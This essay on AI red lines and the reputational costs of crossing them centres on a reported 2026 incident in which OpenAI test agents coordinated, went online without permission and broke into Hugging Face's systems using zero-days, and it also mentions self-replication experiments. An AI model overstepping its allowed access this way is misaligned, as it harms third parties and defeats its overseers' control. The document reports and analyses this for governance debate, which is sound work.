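The harm is harder to establish. Hugging Face said at first that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but that it had found no sign of changes to its public models. Booth (2026) noted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, though the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Investigating and repairing the damage must have cost both companies money, but the Beijing statement does not specify how large a loss counts as "serious".

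Other rules set numerical thresholds, and the incident fell well short of them. California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In OpenAI's framework, "severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. LawAI, a legal think tank, thought it "far from clear" whether the state laws required OpenAI to report the breach. Jonathan Snow of the California governor's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that the breach had not met his state's threshold.

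Taken literally, though, the Beijing line forbids any system "able to" carry out a seriously harmful attack, even if the attack it actually carries out does little damage. The agents had obtained administrator-level control over part of another company's infrastructure, and they very likely could have caused serious losses there if they had tried to destroy data rather than find test answers. On this reading, a system had crossed the line and the incident revealed it, but if the line requires actual losses, nobody has shown a crossing.

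OpenAI could also question whether any system had the forbidden ability, if "system" means a single agent. Hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries, and the company thought this took them well beyond what any one of them could have done alone. Applying a safety rule only to single agents would be odd, since developers commonly run many agents together.

### The incident and OpenAI's Critical threshold

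The halt pledge in OpenAI's framework is a better test than the Beijing line, because it is more detailed and OpenAI wrote it. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws across a wide range of protected systems, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish. (A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.)

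| Words of the threshold | Evidence that the incident met them | Grounds for denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws: "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Agents found and used several zero-days | It is unclear whether these included the most severe kinds |
| Finding flaws: "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's | Two companies are hardly "many", and neither runs a power grid |
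| Finding flaws: "without human intervention" | No human directed the attack | Little |
| Planning attacks: "novel strategies for cyberattacks" | Agents combined several zero-days in one campaign | Woodward saw no wholly new method of hacking |
| Planning attacks: "hardened targets" | OpenAI's technical report says that agents attacked "hardened production environments" | Some of the passwords they used were already public |
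| Planning attacks: "only a high level desired goal" | Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face | The test did tell them to look for complex ways to exploit software |

Encode and the Midas Project had argued that the incident met the threshold, but the Midas Project's founder also gave Nolan the best excuse for denying it. "All severity levels" might require a flaw that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had found one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

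That excuse applies only to the part of the threshold about finding flaws. The critics have a stronger case on the part about planning attacks, where the main dispute is over the word "novel". The framework's examples of novel operations include any "involving novel zero-days", so by that standard the attack was novel, even if it was an ingenious combination of familiar techniques, as Woodward's comment suggests. OpenAI also described the targets as hardened, which meets another of the requirements. It remains unclear whether a test that asks a model to exploit particular pieces of software gives it "only" a high-level goal. Nobody had mentioned Hugging Face, though, so the agents seem to have planned that part themselves.

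### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not address this argument in July. Fortune (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July, saying the investigation was continuing. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, a spokesperson promised a technical report. On 28 July the company added that it would consider the matter under its framework once the review was complete.

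OpenAI made its position clearer in a 7 August announcement about a different model, Astra. It said that Astra had played no part in the break-in and that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. In its 26 August account, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" but did not say how it rated the research model.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold and called it the first model designated at that level, so the company had not given the research model the same rating. The post gives no reason for treating the two differently. There may be a good one, since OpenAI had spent weeks testing whether Astra met the threshold, including an assessment in which experts watched it break into a well-protected browser and operating system, whereas the evidence about the research model came largely from an accident.

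OpenAI nevertheless treated the research model roughly as a Critical rating would have required. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and it locked the files away. But because it never said that the model had met the threshold, nobody outside the company can tell whether the halt pledge influenced the decision. A company with no such pledge might well have shut down a model that had just hacked another business.

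Timing is also a difficulty, because a company that promises to halt at a threshold can do so only once it recognises that a model has reached it. OpenAI was slow to recognise what its agents were doing. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the test and decided that they did not need to stop it. The research model may have had Critical abilities throughout these weeks.

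OpenAI did admit that Astra had reached the threshold, and it released the model two days later. This was consistent with its framework, which permits release once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work and strengthened its protections, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The Beijing statement makes no exception for models with safeguards. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance seems to be what its signatories wanted to prohibit, however well the developer guards it. A signatory could therefore fairly say that OpenAI had crossed a red line, even though OpenAI could fairly say that it had kept its own promise. OpenAI's best answer would be that the product, with its safeguards switched on, is not "able" to attack anyone.

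### Precise lines that miss the danger

The 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) were split on whether red lines were a good idea. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit whose crossing should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and participants included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the discussion concerned AI systems that could take over AI research, which is close to the Beijing line on self-improvement.

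Supporters of red lines also saw problems with them. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that inspired it. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model might reach the score without being dangerous, or become dangerous without reaching it. "Self-improvement" describes the danger better but is almost impossible to check. Programmers have long used software to make other software run faster, so in a loose sense AI has always helped to improve itself.

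A researcher at a leading AI company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Others worried that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. One participant thought almost any threshold chosen now would later look "pretty silly". Five participants said they preferred transparency, such as a duty to report progress, often before the interviewers asked about it.

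The study does not show how common these views are. Of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited, 25 agreed to take part, and many of these were recruited through personal contacts. But the forecaster's point does not depend on how many people share it, and both cases illustrate it. Two ordinary models passed the Fudan team's precise test without becoming any harder to control. A break-in fell below California's precise damage threshold, even though the developer of the AI models that carried it out called it a warning shot.

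One former employee of a leading AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A dumb rule has some merit if the alternative is to let the developer decide each case. If the Beijing signatories had written that no AI system may enter another organisation's computers without permission, Hugging Face could have proved a crossing from its own records, and the rule would have contained no adjectives for OpenAI to dispute.

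That simpler rule would also have covered some much less serious events. During the same incident, the agents logged in to two accounts on other services with passwords that someone had left exposed online, and only read what was there. Each login would count as a crossing, just as the attack on Hugging Face would. The rule would not cover a model that taught a criminal how to break into systems but never broke into one itself. An issuer could exclude trivial cases by setting a minimum level of damage, but would then have to decide how much damage is serious.

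## What scientists and NGOs pay

If everyone agrees that an AI developer has crossed a red line, the scientists or NGOs who declared the line have not gone back on a threat, but people may still think less of them. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) define a reputation as a belief about someone's traits or habits based on their past behaviour. They advise scholars to specify what the reputation is for and who holds the belief. At least four reputations matter to those who declare a red line.

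| Reputation for | What others believe about the issuer | What a crossing tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | It acts on its threats | Nothing, unless it threatened something |
| Accuracy | Its warnings usually prove right | Something, once they see whether harm follows |
| Impartiality | It isn't serving a company, a party or itself | Very little |
| Influence | Governments and developers do what it asks | At least one developer did not |

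### Resolve and honesty

Most research on reputation in international relations concerns states' resolve. *Redefining the Debate over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, 2021) argues that scholars have neglected other important types of reputation.

Robert Jervis had earlier written about a "signalling reputation", which Dafoe and colleagues define as a reputation for doing what one says one will do, including keeping promises and carrying out threats. A government that always announced it would back down, and then did, would have an excellent signalling reputation but no reputation for resolve. If a developer crosses one of the Beijing lines, the signatories haven't broken a promise, so their signalling reputation should survive.

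Anne Sartori's theory of diplomacy fits the scientists' situation better because it concerns statements that require no sacrifice to make. In *The Might of the Pen*, she argues that such statements can still be believable if states value a reputation for honesty. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. A state may therefore do better to admit that it won't fight over a minor issue, so that others believe it when it says it will fight over a major one.

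A state bluffs by overstating its willingness to fight. The equivalent for a scientist would be to overstate how dangerous they think a system is. If a red line is crossed and no harm follows, that doesn't prove the scientist exaggerated, since an honest scientist can be wrong, or can be right about a risk that doesn't materialise. But outsiders can't easily tell an honest mistake from an exaggeration, so a scientist who loses a reputation for accuracy may also lose their reputation for honesty.

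### How much one crossing should change people's minds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives a rough idea of what a crossing could do to a reputation for accuracy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of 200 issuers are reliable and the audience can't tell which. The audience thinks visible harm follows 60 percent of crossings if the issuer is reliable and 10 percent if it isn't.

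Now a developer crosses a line declared by each of the 200 issuers. Harm follows for 60 of the reliable issuers and 10 of the unreliable ones. If the audience sees harm, the chance that the issuer is reliable is 60 out of 70, or about 86 percent. If it sees none, 40 reliable and 90 unreliable issuers remain, so the chance is 40 out of 130, or about 31 percent. The audience updates its estimate in the same way after each further crossing.

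| What the audience has seen | Chance that the issuer is reliable |
|---|---|
| No crossing yet | 50% |
| One harmless crossing | 31% |
| Two harmless crossings | 16% |
| One harmful crossing | 86% |
| Two harmless crossings, then a harmful one | 54% |

With these numbers, one harmful crossing more than makes up for two harmless ones. An issuer who expects a crossing to cause harm eventually can therefore accept some embarrassment before then.

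The result depends heavily on the figure of 60 percent, and most issuers of AI red lines never claimed anything like it. The Beijing signatories said that unsafe AI *may* pose catastrophic risks. We forbid drunk driving even though most drunk drivers get home safely, and a safe journey doesn't discredit the law. A more modest claim changes the audience's trust less, whether or not harm follows. If the audience expected visible harm after only 15 percent of crossings from a reliable issuer, a harmless crossing would lower its trust in the issuer from 50 percent to 49, and a harmful one would raise it to just 60.

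A crossing also changes trust in the issuer only if people notice it, and the Fudan team's announcement about self-replication drew no visible response from governments. If only a fifth of an audience hears about a harmless crossing, average trust falls from 50 percent to 46. An issuer who warned of human extinction can never get credit for being right, and has to hope that people treat smaller accidents as evidence.

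### What false alarms do to trust

Weather forecasters know far more about false alarms than anyone in AI. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried about a "cry-wolf effect", in which people who hear too many of them stop taking shelter. Some people do react this way. In Carnation, Washington, a town downstream of a dam, the warning siren has gone off by mistake many times. A resident told Nautilus that if she heard it again, she would wait to find out whether the danger was real, although she suspected this was the wrong decision.

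Surveys suggest that most people are more forgiving. In *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to local weather records. About 30 percent lived in counties where every tornado warning over the previous five years had been false. Neither the local false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

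In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) reached a less comforting result by asking people what they had done within a month of a real warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But a county's actual false-alarm rate was unrelated to how common people thought false alarms were. People seem unlikely to lose trust because of a rate they hadn't noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

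In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter instead compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes across the United States from 1986 onwards. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms, even after accounting for the strength of the storm and the length of the warning. This is worrying, but casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

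Failing to warn can also reduce trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people trusted the National Weather Service less if they thought it raised false alarms or missed tornadoes, and that people with less trust were less willing to respond to future warnings. With volcanoes, officials seem to be criticized more for failing to warn than for false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, which later assessments judged justified although no major eruption followed, with the lasting criticism of officials who gave inadequate warning at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985. A scientist who fears ridicule for declaring a red line should weigh it against the criticism that would follow if they kept quiet and a catastrophe came.

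Forecasters can protect themselves by stating probabilities. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people were more likely to trust and follow snow and ice warnings that included a probability, while reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to compliance (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015). AI red lines almost never come with probabilities. An issuer could easily add a sentence such as "we think one system in twenty with this ability would cause serious harm within a year", so that a harmless crossing would not contradict the warning.

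These findings don't apply directly to AI. A family in Alabama loses half an hour by sheltering from a tornado that never comes, whereas a company that halts a training run may lose its lead over its competitors, so it has much more reason to keep track of false alarms. Although tornado warnings name a place and a time, Trainor and colleagues found that people disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm, and noted that the weather service never officially tells them when one has occurred. The confusion would be much greater over an AI red line with no deadline and no agreed test.

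### Experts whom people expect to exaggerate

Scientists may lose trust by telling governments what to do, even before a red line is crossed, but the risk seems to depend on what they recommend. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested this with 1,235 Americans, who each read a post by a fictional climate scientist. The post described a research finding, called for action on climate change, or recommended a specific policy. Respondents found him about as credible when he called for action or recommended limits on emissions from coal plants as when he only reported a finding. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations.

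Taking sides in party politics is more dangerous. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the economist Floyd Zhang later told a random half of a large group of Americans about it. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were 38 percent less likely to ask for its articles about COVID-19. Biden supporters' views of the journal hardly changed. Nobody had shown that the journal was wrong about anything, so the endorsement damaged its reputation for impartiality rather than accuracy.

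Such a loss resembles a president's belligerence cost, because the issuer incurs it by making the declaration, whether or not a developer later crosses the line. Its size depends on which line the issuer chose. A scientist who opposes AI-designed plagues will offend few people, but one who asks for a world AI authority will annoy people who dislike the United Nations.

*Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) offers a reason why audiences might ignore even an honest expert. Suppose a company would gain 10 by building a system that would do 50 in damage worldwide, and would bear 1 percent of that damage. An expert who cares about everybody wants the company to stop, because the damage exceeds the gain. A selfish company would stop only if it thought the total damage was above 1,000, because only then would its own share exceed 10. The company knows that the expert has a motive to say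 "above 1,000" whatever the truth is, so it ignores the expert even when the damage really would be above 1,000.

Colo and Pommey developed their model for climate change, and they show that communication tends to fail when, as with polluters, there are many contributors and each bears little of the damage. Leading AI developers, by contrast, are few, and a disaster that killed everyone would kill their own staff. By this logic, developers should find it easier to believe scientists who warn about extinction than scientists who warn about harm to strangers, though claims about extinction are also harder to support with evidence.

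Experimental evidence supports the model's emphasis on motives. Colo and Pommey cite Arthur Lupia's finding that people judged a speaker by perceived expertise and by whether the speaker seemed to share their interests. Once he accounted for both, party and ideology made no further difference. If this holds for AI, crossing a red line without causing harm could hurt the issuer's credibility by casting doubt on its expertise. But a developer who already thinks the issuer has different interests may have little trust in it to lose.

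### NGOs and the people who fund them

NGOs depend on being believed. *Beyond virtue* (Gourevitch and Lake, 2012) reports surveys in which people trust NGOs more than governments or businesses to deal with social problems. People usually can't check an NGO's work, so they rely on its apparent good intentions. *Credibility and compromises* (2012), the concluding chapter of the same book, argues that NGOs without credibility are almost certain to fail, and that credible ones may still fail because the task is too big or too few people share their aims.

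The examples in the book, which Gourevitch and Lake edited with Janice Gross Stein, mostly concern honesty and independence. Consumers were reluctant to trust a label for hand-woven rugs when the manufacturers controlled the organisation behind it. Friendly critics attacked Kiva, a charity that arranges small loans, for oversimplifying its lending process on its website. By contrast, a humanitarian group that can't feed everyone has failed at something, but that alone is no reason to call it a fraud. An NGO that declares an AI red line that a company then ignores is in much the same position. It would probably lose more credibility if people learned that one of the company's competitors had paid for the campaign.

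Donors, however, want results. *The reputation trap of NGO accountability* (Gent, Crescenzi and colleagues, 2015) models a donor who can't tell directly whether an NGO is competent and so looks at its past successes. The NGO then has a motive to choose work that produces visible results before the next funding decision and that it can claim credit for, even if other work would do more lasting good. Their example is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediated between the Indonesian government and rebels in Aceh. The agreements it helped to reach drew a lot of publicity and later collapsed, but the centre kept using them as evidence of its quality.

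A declaration of AI red lines gives an NGO something to show donors. It takes months rather than decades to produce, and the NGO can count the signatures and newspaper articles. Nobody can tell whether the declaration is the reason a developer respects a line, and if a developer crosses one, the NGO can tell donors that the problem is more urgent than ever. Donors may therefore punish an NGO more for failing to produce a declaration than for failing to prevent a crossing. No study has tested this for AI groups, and donors who care about outcomes could question whether declarations work after the second or third ignored petition.

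The most respected NGOs have a different problem, which Sarah Stroup and Wendy Wong call the authority trap in their book of that name. Political Science Now's *Theme Panel* summarises their argument that leading international NGOs get their authority from states, companies, the public and other NGOs, and that the more of these audiences defer to them, the less freely they can propose radical change. An announcement from Middlebury College, where Stroup teaches, names Greenpeace, Oxfam and Amnesty among the groups that hold back to protect their standing.

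On this account, a respected issuer bears part of the loss in advance by asking for less than it thinks necessary. The Global Call's organisers kept a very broad coalition together by endorsing no specific red line, but this gave developers nothing specific to avoid.

### The pause that never came

The best real test so far of what happens to people whose AI demands fail began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This was in effect a temporary red line with a clear deadline. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

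No laboratory agreed to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance and that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. The six months ended in September without a moratorium anywhere.

Most of the well-known criticism came in the first few weeks, before anyone could say that the demand for a pause had failed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a paper about the dangers of language models accused the signatories of spreading hype about imaginary future minds while neglecting the harm that AI companies were already doing. The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought a pause would hold back useful work. Journalists discovered that some of the early signatures were fake, including one in Xi Jinping's name.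 These criticisms concerned the signatories' judgement and priorities and the organisers' carelessness, so they would have applied even if every laboratory had paused.

Musk gave people a better reason to doubt his sincerity. He had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month, and it released its first chatbot in November. He may technically have kept to the letter's terms, since that chatbot was weaker than GPT-4. But someone who asks competitors to stop while he catches up clearly stands to gain if they agree, and Lupia's research suggests audiences would care about this kind of conflict of interest.

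In a YouGov poll of more than 20,000 Americans in early April 2023, 69 percent supported a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group, gave respondents arguments on both sides and found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against. Neither poll asked about the people demanding the pause, and no study has measured whether people trusted the signatories less after the six months ended.

Officials' later actions give little sign of a penalty, at least for the scientists. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on AI law wrote that they disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but accepted its core message, that AI needed urgent political attention. One of them, Brando Benifei, later signed the Global Call. In July, Bengio and Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In November the British government hosted the first international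 summit on AI safety and chose Bengio to lead a scientific report on the risks. The 2026 edition drew on 100 experts, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

We can't conclude that signing the letter helped Bengio, who had already won the Turing Award and would probably have received such invitations anyway. But signing evidently did not disqualify him. One reason may be that nobody expected the laboratories to obey. Dafoe and colleagues point out that people have fewer expectations about when a low-status state should stand firm than about when a powerful one should. Similarly, we learn little about signatories' influence from an ignored petition if everyone already thought it would be ignored. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed early signatories in 2023 and found that few had thought a pause was likely.

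The reputation for accuracy suffered later, mainly in Washington. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no company's AI had improved itself so fast that it left the others behind. He was criticising AI pessimists in general, and many signatories had never predicted such a takeoff. But if crossing a red line without harm hurts the people who declared it, it probably does so through criticism like this. Developers had by then trained many models more powerful than GPT-4, and the disaster that Sacks associated with the pessimists had not happened. Sacks had opposed heavy AI regulation all along, so we can't tell how much the evidence changed his mind.

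### Whether 2026 vindicated the people who warned

In February 2026 Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that researchers now had evidence for them. The hacking of Hugging Face in July was far more dramatic. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* treats it as confirmation of arguments the careers advice organisation has made since 2016. The organisation has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it can point to unlikely converts. A week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the hack, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, and Altman agreed.

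Altman, whose company's model had defined the 2023 limit, thus came to support something like the signatories' general aim. This is good evidence that the demand was not absurd. It is weaker evidence that the signatories influenced him, since a serious accident at his own company apparently moved him further than three years of petitions had.

Other people drew the opposite lesson from the same events. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the replies its author received after posting about the incident on Bluesky. Some people called it a marketing stunt to make OpenAI's models look powerful. Others said there was nothing to fear because software has no intentions, or that the models were only imitating stories about hackers. The author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found the marketing theory ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice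 for days. These replies come from one journalist's followers and don't show how common such views are.

The Bayesian example helps explain why one incident can produce different reactions. Someone who counts it as a harmful crossing would raise their trust in the people who gave the warnings to 86 percent, from 50. Someone who notices that Hugging Face suffered no major damage might count it as harmless and lower their trust to 31 percent. Someone who thinks AI companies stage such events would expect apparent harm equally often whether or not the warnings were sound, so their trust would stay at 50 percent.

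A more serious objection to the 2023 signatories than those replies is that they asked for a halt at GPT-4, and people around the world have since used much more powerful models without a catastrophe. As a limit on capability, GPT-4 now looks far too low. The signatories could answer that they never called GPT-4 catastrophic, and that they wanted to use the six months to develop shared safety rules under independent oversight. Such oversight was still limited in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, the only independent investigation consisted of three researchers with six days of supervised access to OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours. On balance, the events of 2026 support the signatories' worry about control much better than their choice of GPT-4 as the limit.

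We do not know whether the public gives them any credit for this. No study has compared trust in the people who issued AI warnings before and after the summer of 2026, and the available polls measure attitudes toward AI instead. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and later disclosures by other AI developers, the figure was about half.

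## What governments and companies pay

Scientists and NGOs seem to lose little when a developer ignores their red lines, but they may be able to impose consequences on somebody else. Human rights groups have worked this way for decades. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink call one of these groups' methods "accountability politics", in which campaigners point out how far a government's conduct falls short of a principle it has publicly accepted.

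One of Keck and Sikkink's examples is the Helsinki Accords of 1975. The Soviet Union wanted Western governments to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in exchange it signed a text that included promises on human rights. Nobody could enforce those promises. In 1976, though, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to record the government's violations, and people elsewhere in the Soviet bloc did the same. The authorities imprisoned many of them, but Western diplomats raised their cases at later conferences, where they could point to the Soviet Union's own signature.

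Campaigners name and shame when they publicise a breach so that others will punish the actor responsible. For this to work on AI, an issuer has to write a standard, a government or company has to endorse it, and critics have to find out when the endorser falls short. The Beijing scientists wrote a standard that no government endorsed. When models built by Meta and Alibaba copied themselves in the Fudan experiment, nobody could accuse either company of breaking its word, because neither had accepted the Beijing lines. Critics have a stronger basis for such accusations under the Seoul commitments, because 20 companies signed them.

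An audience cost is, strictly, the penalty for making an empty threat, and a government that ignores a line it has endorsed is breaking a promise instead. But both draw a similar complaint about inconsistency, and political scientists have tested that complaint in much the same way.

### Whether voters punish a broken agreement

In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin asked Americans about a president's decision on trade barriers and told a randomly chosen group that the decision would break an international agreement. People without strong views on trade thought less of the president if he broke an agreement. People who already favoured or opposed trade barriers mostly judged the policy itself and gave the agreement little weight.

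Snyder and Borghard argued that voters care more about policy than consistency, and Chaudoin's result suggests they were right about the voters who care most about the issue. Critics of a broken commitment may find it easier to sway voters on AI than on trade, because few people have firm opinions about whether a model should be able to copy itself. But people without firm opinions on a subject seldom follow news about it. Chaudoin's respondents learned about the agreement from the survey, and nobody will inform voters in the same way when an AI company misses a deadline it accepted in Seoul.

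Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied a closer parallel, the Paris Agreement on climate change, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022). Under the agreement, each country sets its own target, as the Seoul companies set their own thresholds, and nobody can fine a country for missing its target. Tingley and Tomz found that Americans became more supportive of compliance when they read that foreign countries had criticised the United States.

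The criticism affected opinion most when the government had done part of what it promised, and less when it had done nothing or everything. A government that had partly complied could reduce the damage by defending itself. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from adversaries. Democrats responded to criticism more than Republicans did.

Most of the companies and governments that have endorsed limits on AI have partly complied, so critics have some reason for optimism. But partial compliance also gives those companies and governments their best excuses. A company that published its safety report three weeks late can say that it did publish one. The critics in the experiment were foreign governments, and a letter from computer scientists might have less effect. The current American administration is Republican, so the voters it most depends on are probably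 among those least swayed by foreign criticism.

### Which governments NGOs criticise

Critics can't complain about everyone, so they might concentrate on governments that have promised a lot, which are the easiest to accuse of hypocrisy. *Climate shaming* (2022) tested this idea by using software to search news reports from 1990 to 2015 for environmental NGOs criticising governments over the climate. The search found 12,947 cases involving 176 countries.

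The idea turned out to be mostly wrong. The researchers' estimates imply that a government expecting 100 such criticisms over some period would have received about 64 if it had joined one more climate treaty, or about 93 if it had passed one more climate law. But joining one more non-binding climate forum outside the UN would have raised the number to about 107.

The researchers accounted for wealth, population and emissions, but governments that join treaties may also differ in unmeasured ways. The researchers also can't tell what the NGOs were thinking. They attribute the rise to NGOs' dislike of ambitious talk in forums that nobody monitors. They also worry that some governments sign treaties they don't intend to follow, because signing protects them from criticism.

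The two Seoul texts resemble the non-binding forums more than the treaties. If NGOs treat AI as they treat the climate, a government that signs another such declaration should expect about 7 percent more criticism, which is unlikely to worry it. But criticism does sometimes work. Between 1990 and 2020, governments that climate NGOs had criticised were more likely to pass climate laws, especially if they depended on trade and had already signed climate agreements. Criticism may have less effect on the United States, which depends less on trade than most countries and is not bound by an AI treaty.

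### Reasons to endorse nothing

A government can avoid accusations of hypocrisy by endorsing no red lines. Suppose a government gains 1 unit of praise for endorsing a red line, but would receive 3 more units of criticism for crossing it than if it had never endorsed it. Endorsing is then worthwhile only if the chance that it will cross the line is below one in three. If critics also direct 1 unit of criticism at each government that refuses to endorse, that threshold rises to two in three.

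| Chance that the government will allow a crossing | Value of endorsing | Value of refusing if nobody minds | Value of refusing if critics attack refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 90% | −1.7 | 0 | −1 |

If governments face no criticism for refusing to endorse a red line, only the safest government endorses it, so critics can hold to account only a government that was unlikely to cross it. If critics also attack refusals, the government with an even chance of crossing the line endorses it too, but the riskiest government still refuses. The climate figures suggest that NGOs do criticise governments that stay out of treaties, so the incentive to refuse may be weaker in practice.

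A government can also win praise without the risk by endorsing a line so vague that nobody can prove it was crossed. Melnick (2025), in *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision*, argues that publicity itself makes pledges less informative. In the model, some leaders want what the public wants and others secretly serve special interests. Each leader announces a plan, which takes no effort, and an international organisation publishes it. The leader then decides how much effort to make, and voters judge the leader by both the plan and the effort.

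If only honest leaders made ambitious pledges, voters would trust anyone who made one, so the other leaders would copy them. In Melnick's equilibrium, both kinds of leader make ambitious pledges equally often. Suppose 60 of 100 leaders are honest and half of each kind make an ambitious pledge. Of the 50 who do, 30 are honest. That is 60 percent, the same share as among all leaders, so voters learn nothing about a leader's honesty from a pledge. Leaders make no more effort than they would if the organisation did not exist.

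In Melnick's model, voters use a pledge only to judge what kind of leader they have. If they also disliked broken promises for their own sake, as many survey respondents do, a leader serving special interests would have more to lose by overpromising. The argument is therefore most convincing where voters forget what a leader pledged, as they probably usually do with AI.

### The thresholds that never arrived

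The ministers who met at Seoul in May 2024 aimed to have proposals for thresholds of severe risk ready by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They missed that date. About 60 countries signed a statement in Paris, but it contained no thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it, although both had signed at Seoul, which Britain co-hosted. The British government said the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

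Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, and several AI scientists complained that governments had pushed safety aside. But these complaints were about priorities, and would have made sense even if nobody had mentioned thresholds at Seoul. The ministers of 27 countries and the EU had made the promise together, so each could wait for the others to act. No accident had yet made voters wonder where the thresholds were.

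Governments have since taken only modest steps at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that matter as markets or regulators but have no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions dealt with how a system is used nearly four times as often as with what it can do. Under restrictions on use, officials usually have to wait for harm before they can act, a delay the ministers' thresholds would have avoided.

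Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions had a binding rule requiring a developer to evaluate its model. Nearly all the public bodies that test models lacked the power to act on what they found. The EU is the main exception, but its governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued their statement, so the promise made at Seoul did not prompt the Act. Kenya and Nigeria, both of which signed at Seoul, were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers, and the summit may have encouraged them.

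### New Delhi and the American refusal

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The first meeting in the series, in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters he hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the final declaration, according to Common Dreams. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI and objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

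The United States promised thresholds at Seoul under President Biden. Donald Trump, who took office eight months later, had never made that promise, so dropping it did not make him inconsistent. If voters punish leaders for breaking their own word, a change of government removes much of the potential audience cost, which seriously weakens any promise that takes longer than an election cycle to fulfil.

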